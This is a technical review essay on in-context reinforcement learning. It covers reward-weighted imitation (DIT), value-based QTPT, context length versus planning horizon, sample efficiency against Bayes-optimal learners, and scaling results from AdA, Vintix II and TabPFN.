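Real records often come from mediocre policies whose mistakes aren't random. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Decision Importance Transformer (DIT), which still imitates recorded actions but gives the better ones more weight. It doesn't need full learning histories or optimal actions.

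DIT first trains two transformers to estimate how much reward usually follows a state and how much follows a particular action in that state. The difference between them is the action's advantage, $A(s,a)$. A third transformer then learns to predict the recorded actions, with each one weighted by

$$w = \exp\big(A(s,a)/\eta\big).$$

Dong and colleagues set $\eta = 1$. An action with an advantage of 1 then gets a weight of about 2.7, more than seven times the weight of about 0.37 for an action with an advantage of −1. An average action gets a weight of 1.

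The experiments compared DIT with Algorithm Distillation, DPT, unweighted imitation, the transformer method Prompt-DT, and SAC, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that learned each test task from scratch. In the dark room, the records mixed optimal and random actions and averaged less than 30 percent of the optimal reward. DIT began below DPT and Algorithm Distillation on the new goals but overtook both within 40 episodes, while SAC and unweighted imitation made little progress. On two simulated robot control problems, DIT beat Algorithm Distillation, Prompt-DT and unweighted imitation. DPT, which had optimal labels, stayed ahead of DIT on the harder problem, in which a robot hand has to reach a target. On linear bandits with 20 arms, DIT did better than UCB and Thompson sampling and slightly worse than DPT.

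The comparison with unweighted imitation is the most informative of these, because it used the same data and the same kind of network. The weighting therefore accounts for the difference in performance. This means a network can improve on mediocre records without training on the right answers, as long as the records include rewards.

The improvement has a definite limit. The policy that DIT aims for has the form

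$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_b(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(A(s,a)/\eta\big),$$

where $\pi_b$ is the policy that produced the data. If that policy never takes some action in a state, $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ is zero, and no weight can change that. Dong and colleagues mixed optimal actions into their dark room data to make sure that the right moves were there to find. Dong and colleagues also think it highly unlikely that a network could infer near-optimal actions from random records alone.

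### Learning values instead of actions

Q-Target Pretrained Transformers, or QTPT, are more successful with random records because they don't imitate at all. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, train a transformer to estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward that would follow it if the agent acted as well as possible from then on. For each recorded step, the training target is

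$$y_t = r_t + \max_{a'} Q_\theta(x_{t+1}, a'),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward received, $x_{t+1}$ is the context after the step, and $Q_\theta$ is the network's own current estimate. In use, the weights stay fixed and the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value.

QTPT differs from imitation because it takes the maximum over the values of the next actions. Suppose the context already shows where the goal is, and a random agent steps from cell A to the neighbouring cell B and then wanders off. An imitator learns to wander off too. QTPT uses only the step from A to B from this record, and values B by the best action available there. If another record shows an agent going from B to the goal, the network can learn that B is valuable, and so is stepping from A to B, even if no agent ever took the whole route.

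Lin and colleagues compared QTPT with a matched transformer that predicts the recorded actions, on linear bandits with 10 arms and 200 pulls. One dataset came from random actions and another from LinUCB, with 100,000 records in each. QTPT did better on both. As the share of expert records fell, its results held up, while those of the action-predicting transformer got much worse.

They also removed parts of the method in a 10-by-10 dark room with 20 goals held out of training:

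| Version of QTPT | Trained on random data | Trained on expert data |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 14.46 ± 3.27 | 18.29 ± 4.06 |
| Recorded total reward as the target | 9.33 ± 3.01 | 13.77 ± 3.68 |
| No context | 0.38 ± 0.61 | 0.34 ± 0.65 |

Without context the agent earned almost nothing, so its score depended on what it found out in the room. The middle row uses the reward the recorded agent went on to collect instead of the value of the best next action. The lower scores suggest that the maximum helps, but the ranges cover only variation between 300 test episodes, not between training runs, so this is tentative. (The scores aren't comparable with DPT's 61.5 in a room of the same size, because DPT had read a record of the room before it started.)

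The results on harder problems are less convincing. With an ant-like robot in a maze, QTPT succeeded 35.9 percent of the time, against 27.0 percent for the imitator and about 20 percent for two other methods. On two simulated kitchen tasks, it beat the imitator by 2.4 and 1.4 points. Each of these figures comes from three or four training runs and averages only the checkpoints with nonzero scores, which leaves out failures. Lin and colleagues don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

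The premise about source algorithms therefore doesn't apply to either QTPT or RL², even though QTPT learns from fixed records and, unlike RL², can't try actions during training. The premise describes a limit of one training objective, and developers can choose another.

### Which situations the data cover

When the network no longer has to copy the recorded actions, the quality of those actions matters less and what they reveal matters more. Zisman and colleagues saw signs of this even with imitation. They made three sets of key-and-door data from policies that scored 50, 30 and 15 percent of the optimum. Trained on the 30 percent data, the network beat the policy that produced them but had trouble learning to find the door. Trained on the 15 percent data, it learned to collect the key but not to find the door. The agents in those records had rarely reached a door with the key in hand, and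 the researchers suggest that the data need plenty of examples of each part of the task.

Data from a better agent can cover less of the environment. An expert takes much the same route every time, so its records contain little about the rest of the room. A random agent plays badly but goes to more places. Lin and colleagues report that QTPT sometimes did better with random data than with expert data in the dark room and in a three-dimensional navigation task. This advantage isn't consistent, since expert data gave the higher average in the table above, though the ranges overlap. Random data also covers long tasks badly, because a random agent rarely completes several steps in the right order.

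*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* calls the distribution of histories the critical design variable for Algorithm Distillation and related methods. It warns against simply deleting low-scoring episodes when the task may change partway through, because some of those failures reveal that old experience no longer applies.

The theory behind QTPT puts a number on coverage. Its guarantee requires that the recorded policy has some chance of doing whatever an optimal policy would do. The shortfall from optimal performance then has a bound that includes the term

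$$\sqrt{L}\; T^2\, n^{-1/4},$$

where $T$ is the length of the task, $n$ is the number of records, and $1/L$ is the smallest probability of any history and action that the recorded policy can produce. The rewards earned by the recorded policy don't appear in it.

In the dark room, an agent that picks among five actions at random has a 1 in $5^8$ (1 in 390,625) chance of producing any particular sequence of eight, so $\sqrt{L}$ is at least 625. Since the term shrinks only with the fourth root of $n$, offsetting that factor would take about 150 billion times as many records. QTPT did far better in practice than this bound suggests, presumably because it treats many different histories as equivalent. The guarantee still weakens quickly as tasks get longer, even when the data include every action an optimal agent would need.

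Gaps in the data also cause errors when the network picks the action with the highest estimated value. This tends to favour actions that the network has overrated, and nothing corrects the estimate for an action that never appears in the data. In bandit experiments with five training seeds, Lin and colleagues found that QTPT still overvalued some of these unsupported actions. QTPT reduced the harm compared with a simpler version, but adding a standard penalty meant to discourage such choices made no reliable further difference.

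## Context length and planning horizon

QTPT's guarantee weakens as tasks get longer, and long tasks are also where in-context learners should struggle most, according to the optimistic argument. Showing that these learners are "short-horizon" requires separate evidence about how far back they remember and how far ahead they plan, because the length of a learner's memory doesn't determine how far ahead it plans.

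### Memory and planning

A chess program needs almost no memory of earlier moves, since the current position contains nearly everything relevant, but it plays for a win that may be 60 moves away. Conversely, a network that predicts the next word of a novel may use the previous 100,000 words, but its training scores each prediction on only that next word.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) sets context length and planning horizon separately. Its agents learn a new task by trial and error while trying to keep down a safety cost, for example from stepping on hazards. Kwon and colleagues trained one agent on contexts of 300 steps and another on contexts of 1,500, both with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.999. With that discount, a reward 300 steps away keeps 74 percent of its weight and one 1,000 steps away keeps 37 percent,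 so rewards far beyond a 300-step context still carry considerable weight.

The same agents looked less far ahead for costs than for rewards. During training, their estimates of future reward extended across episodes, but their estimates of future cost stopped at the end of each episode, which lasted at most 30 steps in the dark room. A single agent can therefore have different planning horizons for different objectives.

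These settings determine what training rewards, and an agent may value a distant reward without knowing how to get it. But to discover from its own experience that an action had a delayed effect, a network needs some trace of the action in its context when the effect appears. With a 300-step window and no notes, it can't connect an action to a reward that arrives 500 steps later. A short context therefore limits what a network can discover about slow consequences, but not how distant its aims can be.

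### How much context learning needs

Algorithm Distillation needed surprisingly little. Laskin and colleagues trained versions of their network with different context sizes and found that it needed 2 to 4 episodes of context to learn near-optimally. Learning first appeared when the context was about one episode long, probably because the start of a new episode then still had most of the previous one in view. (Their text says that this test used the plain dark room, and the caption of their chart says the key-and-door room. The context was therefore 40 to 80 steps or 100 to 200.)

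Their tests in these rooms ran for 1,000 episodes, so the network could perform well long after its first discoveries had dropped out of the context. This is probably because each time the agent walks to the goal, it puts the goal's location back into its recent history. The agent can retain a fact for longer than the context window as long as it keeps acting on it, but if it missed the goal for several episodes in a row, it would have to search again.

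Laskin and colleagues named long episodes as the main limitation of their method. If one attempt at a task takes 10,000 steps, 2 to 4 attempts take 20,000 to 40,000 steps, far more than could fit in their networks' context.

The effect of a shorter context can also vary greatly between similar tasks. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended Algorithm Distillation by adding a running estimate of long-run reward to the context. They trained one model with a context of 400 steps and another with 200, then tested both on 20 new layouts of each of two small mazes. The agent has to find the gaps in a series of walls in one maze, and safe crossings through streams of lava in the other.

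| Maze | Average score, 400-step context | Average score, 200-step context |
|---|---|---|
| Lava | 0.921 ± 0.051 | 0.832 ± 0.282 |
| Walls | 0.945 ± 0.015 | 0.037 ± 0.053 |

Halving the context removed about a tenth of the score in one maze and nearly all of it in the other. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Lava kills the agent, so failed attempts in the lava maze may be short enough for several to fit into 200 steps, while an agent lost among walls can wander for much longer. A failed training run could also have contributed to the score of 0.037. The ranges in the table don't rule this out, because they cover variation between layouts, not between training runs.

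### Contexts longer than those in training

A network must also be able to use a long context, which a bigger window alone doesn't ensure. Kwon and colleagues tested their two agents in a dark room with hidden hazards. The goals and hazards were mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edges in the test. One agent was trained with a context of about 10 episodes and the other with about 50, but both had a window of 1,500 steps in the test.

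| Training context | Return at episode 10 | Cost at episode 10 | Return at episode 50 | Cost at episode 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 0.834 | 1.148 | 0.532 | 4.664 |
| 1,500 steps | 0.751 | 2.384 | 0.980 | 0.617 |

At episode 10, the agent trained on short contexts earned more and ran into fewer hazards. By episode 50 it was far behind, although it had five times as much experience to draw on. The extra experience hurt its performance, presumably because it had never learned to use such a long history. Kwon and colleagues don't report what happens if the test window shrinks back to 300 steps, so the result concerns the length of the training contexts more than memory size.

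Their next experiment suggests that a smaller window might not have been enough. They ran two simulated robots, Point and Car, for 100 episodes, after training on contexts that covered about 20. They kept the window at its training length of 1,500 steps. Point's return fell from 0.642 at episode 20 to 0.339 at episode 100, and its cost rose from 1.7 to 11.5. Car's return fell from 0.911 at episode 20 to 0.039 at episode 50 and didn't recover.

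The contents of the input might explain this decline, but its length can't. After episode 20, the window no longer contains the agent's early exploration, and it begins partway through a history that is longer than those in training. Algorithm Distillation avoids part of this problem because Laskin and colleagues trained on stretches from anywhere in a learning history. That may be why their network lasted for 1,000 episodes, but the two methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

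An inner learner is therefore limited by its context, but the size of the window is often not the tightest limit. Point and Car were limited by how long a run of experience outer training had prepared them for.

### Diminishing returns from more examples

An in-context learner can also become less efficient while its predictions are still improving. Joo and Klabjan (2025) measured this in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* by comparing transformers with a Bayes-optimal learner on a prediction task where they could calculate the best possible answer.

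Each task was a curve made by adding sine and cosine waves. The number of frequencies varied from 1 to 10, and the learner had to infer that number and the size of each wave from noisy points on the curve. The optimal learner fits a curve for every possible number of frequencies, then averages the fits, weighting each by how probable its number of frequencies is given the data. Joo and Klabjan trained a separate 12-layer transformer for each combination of three noise levels and three signal strengths. The transformers saw up to 50 points per curve in training and up to 100 in the test.

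Earlier studies had mostly compared errors after the same number of examples. Joo and Klabjan instead fixed the error and counted examples. Let $N_b(r)$ be the smallest number of examples with which learner $b$ gets its average error down to $r$. Their performance ratio is then

$$R(r) = \frac{N_{\text{transformer}}(r)}{N_{\text{optimal}}(r)}.$$

If the optimal learner needs 20 examples to reach a given error and the transformer needs 22, the ratio is 1.1. This ratio is a form of sample efficiency with an explicit target score.

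The ratio was at most 1.1 for easy targets, which the transformers reached with about 19 examples or fewer on average. It rose to about 1.2 for harder targets and about 1.45 for the hardest. Joo and Klabjan summarize this as the transformers often needing 1.5 times as many examples at high accuracy. The targets came from the range of errors that the transformers reached, so the comparison leaves out any higher accuracy.

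A second comparison included such cases. It used standard statistical methods that choose one number of frequencies and fit a single curve, which takes less computation than averaging over all of them. With few examples, the transformers beat these methods at every combination of noise and signal, because choosing one number is risky when there is little data. When the target was high accuracy, the standard methods did better, and in about a fifth of cases the transformers couldn't reach the target even with three times as many examples as the best method needed.

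Their errors kept falling as examples accumulated, but the gap between their predictions and the optimal ones stopped shrinking after a few examples. Two of the statistical methods kept getting closer to optimal. RL² similarly outperformed competing methods in short trials but was outperformed in long ones.

### Is the inefficiency built in?

Joo and Klabjan argue that the problem is intrinsic to in-context learning. They split the avoidable part of the error after $t$ examples into two terms:

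$$\text{avoidable error}(t) = \epsilon_{\text{Bayes}}(t) + \epsilon_{\text{XS}}(t).$$

The transformer's error is the sum of two terms. The first is the error that even the optimal learner makes because it is still unsure of the task, and it falls as examples arrive. The second, the excess risk, is the transformer's additional error. If the excess risk never drops below some fixed amount, the transformer needs a lower first term than the optimal learner does to reach the same total error. Lowering that term takes more and more examples, because each new one reduces it by less than the one before.

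Joo and Klabjan illustrate the effect by assuming that the optimal learner's error is $C/\sqrt{t}$ for some constant $C$. To reach a target $q$, it needs $C^2/q^2$ examples. A transformer with a constant excess risk $\epsilon$ needs $C^2/(q-\epsilon)^2$. With invented values of $C = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$:

| Target error | Examples, optimal learner | Examples, transformer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
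| 0.10 | 100 | 123 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 625 | 1.6 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | never | – |

A very small flaw therefore hardly matters for rough answers but becomes decisive for precise ones. The theorem shows more generally, without assuming this particular formula, that the shortfall can stay constant only if the excess risk is tiny compared with what the model learns from a single new example, or if new examples hardly lose value as they accumulate. Neither condition is likely to hold over very long contexts.

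The theorem is sound if excess risk stays above a fixed level, but the evidence for that assumption comes from small transformers, so "intrinsic" is too strong a word. The proof doesn't rule out a network whose excess risk keeps falling, or one whose excess risk is so low that the ratio stays near 1 at any accuracy people care about. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks that were virtually indistinguishable from optimal learners, although only on 20-step tasks.

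Joo and Klabjan tested whether longer training contexts and larger networks would help. They raised the number of points per training curve from 50 to 100 and 200, and tried networks of half, double and triple the original capacity. Both longer contexts and larger networks lowered the excess risk, but it still didn't fade as examples accumulated. These tests covered only one combination of noise and signal, and even the largest network was tiny compared with current language models.

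Training length probably also accounts for part of the inefficiency. At 50 examples, the most that the main transformers saw in training, the ratio was at most about 1.2. Much of the later rise came at targets that took more than 50 examples to reach, and the excess risk grew sharply beyond 100. Joo and Klabjan reply that the errors show no obvious break at 50 examples except when the noise is strong, and that some inefficiency was already present with fewer examples. Both observations fit a learner that is slightly flawed within its training length and gets worse beyond it.

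The result supports the claim that inner learners can be weak in sample efficiency and perhaps in asymptotic performance. The weakness is modest over the measured range, since a learner that needs 45 percent more examples than the best possible one is still strong by most standards.

### Why long horizons are expensive to train

Training on longer runs of experience might be a remedy, but it takes much more compute. A transformer compares each step in its context with the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the context length. Going from 300 to 1,500 steps requires 25 times as many comparisons.

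Feedback is a larger problem. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a report on how much computation it might take to train transformative AI, Ajeya Cotra introduced the idea of effective horizon length. This is how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. In simplified form, the computation needed for training is

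$$F \times H \times N,$$

where $H$ is the effective horizon length, $N$ is the number of such pieces of feedback that training needs, and $F$ is the computation the model uses per second of experience. Suppose a model needs a million pieces of feedback (an invented number). If each takes one second of experience, the total is less than 12 days. At one hour each it is 114 years, and at one month each it is more than 83,000 years. Developers can run many copies in parallel to save time, but they still pay for the computation.

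Noise makes matters worse. Say that one action changes the final reward by $\delta$ on average, and that each of the $T$ steps in an attempt adds independent random variation with variance $\sigma^2$. Detecting the effect of the action then takes roughly $T\sigma^2/\delta^2$ attempts. Each attempt lasts $T$ steps, so the total experience is about

$$\frac{T^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

A task ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much experience in this simple model.

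The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A programmer may work on a project for a month, but automatic tests give feedback on each piece of code within seconds. Next-word prediction is an extreme case, since a model gets feedback on every word of a long book. Training on quick feedback can therefore produce skills useful in long tasks, though how far this goes is an empirical question.

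Learned value estimates are another way to shorten the wait. Zhang and colleagues think that ordinary in-context learners adapt poorly partly because they judge an action by everything that happened after it,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

which includes a lot of luck. Their model also predicts how much reward it will earn in the long run and writes that prediction, $v$, into its context at every step. It can then judge an action by $r_t + \gamma v_{t+1}$, without waiting for the rest of the episode. Zhang and colleagues prove that this quantity is never noisier than the full sum if the prediction is exactly right. Real predictions contain errors, and the researchers present the idea that the network learns in this way as an interpretation, not something they have proved.

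The model relies on the predictions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with zeros, its score in the maze with walls fell from 0.942 to 0.090. Removing an input that a network trained with often breaks it, so the drop is little evidence that the predictions were worth adding. A better comparison is with a version that learned to make the same predictions but never wrote them into its context, which also did worse than the full model. The full model's advantage over plain Algorithm Distillation was small on familiar kinds of maze but larger on some kinds that neither model had trained on. In a small room with a key and a locked door, for example, it scored 0.76, compared with 0.45 for plain Algorithm Distillation.

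The training problem is harder when outer training scores an in-context learner on learning itself. To reward good exploration over 50 episodes, training has to take account of what happens in those episodes. An agent that learned usefully over months of work might need feedback on months of work, unless the ability to learn over shorter periods carries over to longer ones. Results from Kwon and colleagues' agents suggest this ability may not carry over well, while Algorithm Distillation's long runs are more encouraging.

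### Getting more out of a limited context

Most experience doesn't need to stay in the context. To search the 9-by-9 dark room efficiently, an agent only has to remember which of the 81 cells it has checked, which takes 81 bits. Once it has found the goal, it only has to remember the goal's location. A test of 1,000 episodes contains 20,000 steps, and the agent could discard nearly all of them without loss.

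The simplest rule is to keep the newest steps and drop the oldest, as Laskin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did. This requires no judgement about which steps matter, but it will discard a vital discovery to make room for routine steps. The In-Context Decision Transformer orders past episodes by reward and makes broad decisions at intervals of several steps, which helps it cover longer tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it did about as well as Algorithm Distillation in the lava mazes but much worse in the mazes with walls, scoring 0.218 in one of them against Algorithm Distillation's 0.929. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, so they may not show the approach at its best. Choosing episodes by reward also risks losing informative failures.

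Summaries save more space. Recurrent networks and Ma and colleagues' version of Algorithm Distillation summarize in numbers, while language-model agents can write a summary in words when their context fills up and continue from it. Any summary has to be made before it's clear which details will matter later, so it can leave out something useful. For example, an agent that records that a door was locked but not what colour it was can't tell whether a red key it finds later is likely to fit. A summary can also keep a mistaken conclusion but drop the evidence against it.

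External memory avoids some of this loss by keeping the full record outside the context, such as in files the agent can search. These records can also outlast the context in which the agent made them. However, the agent has to know what to look for, and whatever it retrieves still takes up space in the context window. Context management can greatly affect performance. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3's interactive puzzles with OpenAI's own context-management features than in the standard setup.

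These methods extend the memory horizon without changing what outer training rewarded, but they can still help a system carry out a long plan. An agent that writes down its aim, what it has finished and what comes next can work on a project for much longer than its context window would otherwise allow.

### Context windows and long tasks in language models

By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted a million tokens, nearly 500 times as many as GPT-3. A context window of that size can hold thousands of solved examples or a long record of an agent's work.

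Language models benefit from longer contexts. Joo and Klabjan cite studies in which performance rose almost continuously as the prompt included more examples. In one, a model that read many examples outperformed models that had a small share of their weights fine-tuned on the same number. Other studies they cite found that careful fine-tuning often beats reading the same number of examples. These comparisons resemble the test of the context limit proposed earlier, in which one copy of a network trains on some experience while another only reads it, and their results are mixed. They leave open the harder half of that test, in which the experience no longer fits in the window.

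METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, uses a 50 percent time horizon to measure how long a task a language model can complete. It estimates how long each task in a set takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. (A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.) Later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

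The hours are human working time, so they don't measure how long the model ran, how much of its context it used, or how much it learned during the task. A model might finish a 12-hour task because it learned from its mistakes as it worked, or because its weights already contained everything the task required. The person's 12 hours might include ten spent learning an unfamiliar programming library that the model already knew.

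The figures are more informative about planning. To finish a task that takes a skilled person most of a day, a model usually has to take many steps that are useful only if the whole task succeeds. This makes it hard to argue that current language models can act only for immediate results. METR's tasks are too short to test whether they would pursue anything over weeks or months.

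## Whether larger scale makes in-context learners stronger

Besides context length, developers can scale up the number of parameters (weights), the memory and the variety of tasks in outer training. The scaling claim is that increasing any of these produces a better inner learner, and that nobody has yet found the point where the improvement stops. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, holds a strong version of this claim. He thinks large networks trained on varied enough data become general learners because learning to learn is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks. His *‘attention ≈ SGD’ directory* collects papers on how transformers might run learning algorithms as they read, including Newton's method, which can converge much faster than ordinary gradient descent.

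No network can do better on average on the training tasks than the Bayes-optimal learner for those tasks, so "no ceiling" needs a qualification. More parameters and memory can bring a network closer to that limit, but only changing the tasks can change the limit.

Sceptics reply that scale mostly adds stored knowledge. In the earlier notation, a system's score on its $n$th attempt is $S_n = S_1 + G_n$, where $G_n$ is its gain from experience since the first attempt. A larger network might have a higher $S_1$ because it stores more knowledge, but the same $G_n$ as a small one. It would then be more capable but no better at learning. A test of the scaling claim therefore has to compare how much large and small networks improve, as well as their scores.

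### AdA

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) was an early large test of this kind in trial-and-error learning. It applied RL² to transformers with up to 265 million parameters, or 533 million counting the rest of the agent. The agent, AdA, acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks.

Each task has a landscape, some objects, a goal and a set of production rules. A rule might state that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The designers can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment, and some combinations of objects are dead ends. AdA sees the world through first-person images and earns reward only while the goal is met. An episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA keeps its memory between the episodes of a trial, as in RL². (The DeepMind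 team swaps the words "episode" and "trial", as Wang and colleagues did.)

For the main single-player agent, outer training covered 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, with one to six episodes per trial. At the simulation's full rate of 30 frames a second, that is more than a century of play. Size was not enough by itself, since an ordinary recurrent network of the same total size failed to adapt, and drawing tasks at random worked much worse than choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's current ability.

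AdA learned from reward rather than by copying a source algorithm. For the first 4 billion steps, though, it also learned to match a smaller teacher network, which had itself learned from reward alone. In a comparison after 22 billion steps, a transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million when both trained without a teacher. With a 23-million-parameter teacher, the large network clearly outperformed the small one. Even a student the same size as its teacher outperformed the teacher on the same total amount of experience. Imitating a teacher early on therefore didn't limit these networks to the teacher's level, presumably because they went on learning from reward.

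The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator and on 30 handwritten ones. They scaled its scores against those of a version fine-tuned on the test tasks. AdA did better with more episodes on more than 80 percent of the generated tasks, with the largest gain from the first episode to the second. In one handwritten task, bringing the wrong pair of objects together makes them disappear. AdA tried different pairs, found the right one, then refined its route. With eight episodes it came close to the fine-tuned version, so on this task at least, learning in context worked nearly as well as fine-tuning.

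Human players also attempted the 30 handwritten tasks, and AdA's median score rose with experience about as steeply as theirs or more steeply, especially over the first few episodes. The absolute scores are harder to compare because the players reported lag, so the team also rescaled each group's results by its own best score. The players solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. They also failed some tasks that AdA solved, probably because they found the controls difficult.

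This is strong evidence about sample efficiency, since AdA needed no more attempts than a person to improve at an unfamiliar task. It's weaker evidence that AdA can learn a wide range of tasks, because all the tasks came from XLand, where it had a century of practice. The tool task suggests that its abilities dropped sharply on the kinds of tasks it had practiced less. A human demonstration helped a lot in some tasks but couldn't make up for gaps in the training distribution.

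### What changed as AdA grew

| What the DeepMind team varied | Range | Effect on scores in new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer parameters | 6 million to 265 million | Higher, with a steeper trend after more episodes |
| Memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher, with a steeper trend after more episodes |
| Pool of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | Higher, and more so for the larger network |

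Larger networks and longer memories improved AdA's weakest results most. Its 20th percentile score, which it exceeded on four-fifths of the tasks, rose more than its median score did. Scale therefore helped AdA perform well across a wider range of tasks within XLand. The team also found that simple environments could limit the benefit of a larger network, so the variety of tasks depends on more than their number.

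Scores after five episodes still rose when memory grew from 1,800 steps to 4,200, even though five episodes last at most 1,500 steps. The likely reason is that each of the six layers can directly access only a sixth of the "effective" memory, which is 300 steps out of 1,800 or 700 out of 4,200. Information from earlier steps reaches a layer indirectly, through the stored outputs of the layer below.

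The memory and the training trials also had to be lengthened together. Agents trained on up to six episodes per trial stopped improving after 13 episodes. An agent trained on up to 24 episodes, with its memory lengthened to 7,200 steps, kept improving in trials that lasted more than half an hour. Lengthening the memory alone didn't help. Kwon and colleagues' agents failed in a similar way when their histories became longer than those in training.

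The steeper trend after more episodes looks like a direct answer to the sceptics, since it suggests that size raises $G_n$ and not just $S_1$. But part of it may come from the way the team plotted the scores. Their charts show roughly straight lines on axes where a straight line means

$$1 - s \approx a N^{-b},$$

with $s$ the score, $N$ the number of parameters, and $a$ and $b$ constants. Each doubling of $N$ then removes the same fraction of the remaining shortfall from a score of 1. Suppose a larger network raises the first-episode score from 0.4 to 0.5 and the last-episode score from 0.8 to 0.9 (invented numbers). Both scores rise by 0.1, so $G_n$ hasn't changed. The first-episode shortfall falls by a sixth, though, and the last-episode shortfall falls by half, so the second line is nearly four times as steep.

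The charts therefore show that larger networks end up closer to the best score after more practice, but not whether they gain more points from that practice. The team also did only one training run for each setting, stopped before performance had fully levelled off, and used the same small teacher for every network size. The largest network wasn't always the best choice for a given amount of computation.

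### More parameters, fewer tasks

The largest recent in-context reinforcement learners differ from AdA in more than size. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a 928-million-parameter agent on 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot control, driving and heating buildings. The agent builds on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, so it learns to predict a skilled demonstrator's action from a context of mixed-quality experience. It trained on about 710 million steps, less than a hundredth of AdA's experience.

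Polubarov and colleagues held back 46 tasks from the same ten domains. They scored the agent so that 0 percent matches random play and 100 percent matches the demonstrator. With 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations in its context, it scored as follows in its four best domains:

| Domain | Score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| MetaDrive (driving) | 102% |
| ControlGym (control problems) | 100% |
| SinerGym (building energy) | 92% |
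| CityLearn (energy use across buildings) | 78% |

When the agent started with an empty context and had to learn by trial and error, it did about as well as with demonstrations in eight of the ten domains. It did worse in the other two, which involve varied manipulation by a robot arm and by a pair of robot hands. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that the agent exploits information well but is still limited at exploring.

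High scores on unseen tasks show breadth, but they don't show that the agent learned much while doing them. In seven of the ten domains, increasing the demonstrations from 500 to 4,000 steps made little difference. Either the agent had what it needed within 500 steps, or its weights already encoded most of what the new task required. The second explanation clearly holds for the training tasks in several domains, where the agent performed near the demonstrator's level in its first episode.

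*Vintix II* doesn't measure the effect of size either. Its agent beat the team's earlier one, which was trained with Algorithm Distillation, but it also had 3.2 times as much data and a different training method. Polubarov and colleagues think the agent has too little data for its size. Language models do best with around 20 tokens of training text per parameter, and this agent had less than one step per parameter. If the same rule applied, it would need about 26 times as much data. The agent also can't work in a domain with a new observation or action format, because each format needs its own input and output layers.

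### TabPFN and tuned decision trees

Scale has produced a more practical success in predicting from tables, such as predicting a new patient's outcome from a table of past patients and their outcomes. For about 20 years the best general methods were gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained a transformer called TabPFN to make such predictions in context. It reads the whole table, including the known outcomes, and predicts the missing ones in a single pass with its weights fixed.

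Outer training used about 100 million synthetic tables and no real ones. To make a table, the program:

1. picks a size, a number of columns and a level of difficulty at random;
2. draws a random network of causes and effects;
3. feeds random noise through it, with small neural networks, decision trees and other functions turning causes into effects;
4. takes some points in the network as columns and another as the outcome, then hides the outcome in some rows.

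TabPFN learns to predict the hidden outcomes. In theory it approximates the Bayes-optimal learner for this distribution of tables, so its performance on real tables depends on how well the designers' random process covers them.

Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with standard methods on 57 real datasets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They scaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. In classification, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings and took 2.8 seconds. CatBoost, the strongest of the boosted-tree methods with default settings, averaged 0.752, and four hours of tuning per dataset raised it only to 0.822. CatBoost still did better than TabPFN on some datasets. The 2.8 seconds also exclude the outer training, which took two weeks on eight graphics processors, as long as 84 four-hour tuning runs. As with any amortised optimizer,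 this training is done only once.

On tables this small, the result is mainly about sample efficiency. Whether an in-context learner also has good asymptotic performance depends on much larger tables, which the first versions couldn't handle:

| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters (classification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 (*Nature*) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
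| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 53 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

TabPFN's early gains came from a better design and better synthetic tables, not from a larger model. Version 2 handled ten times as many rows as version 1 with about a quarter of the parameters. TabPFN-3 can also take 2,000 columns, but with that many its developers vouch for it only up to 100,000 rows.

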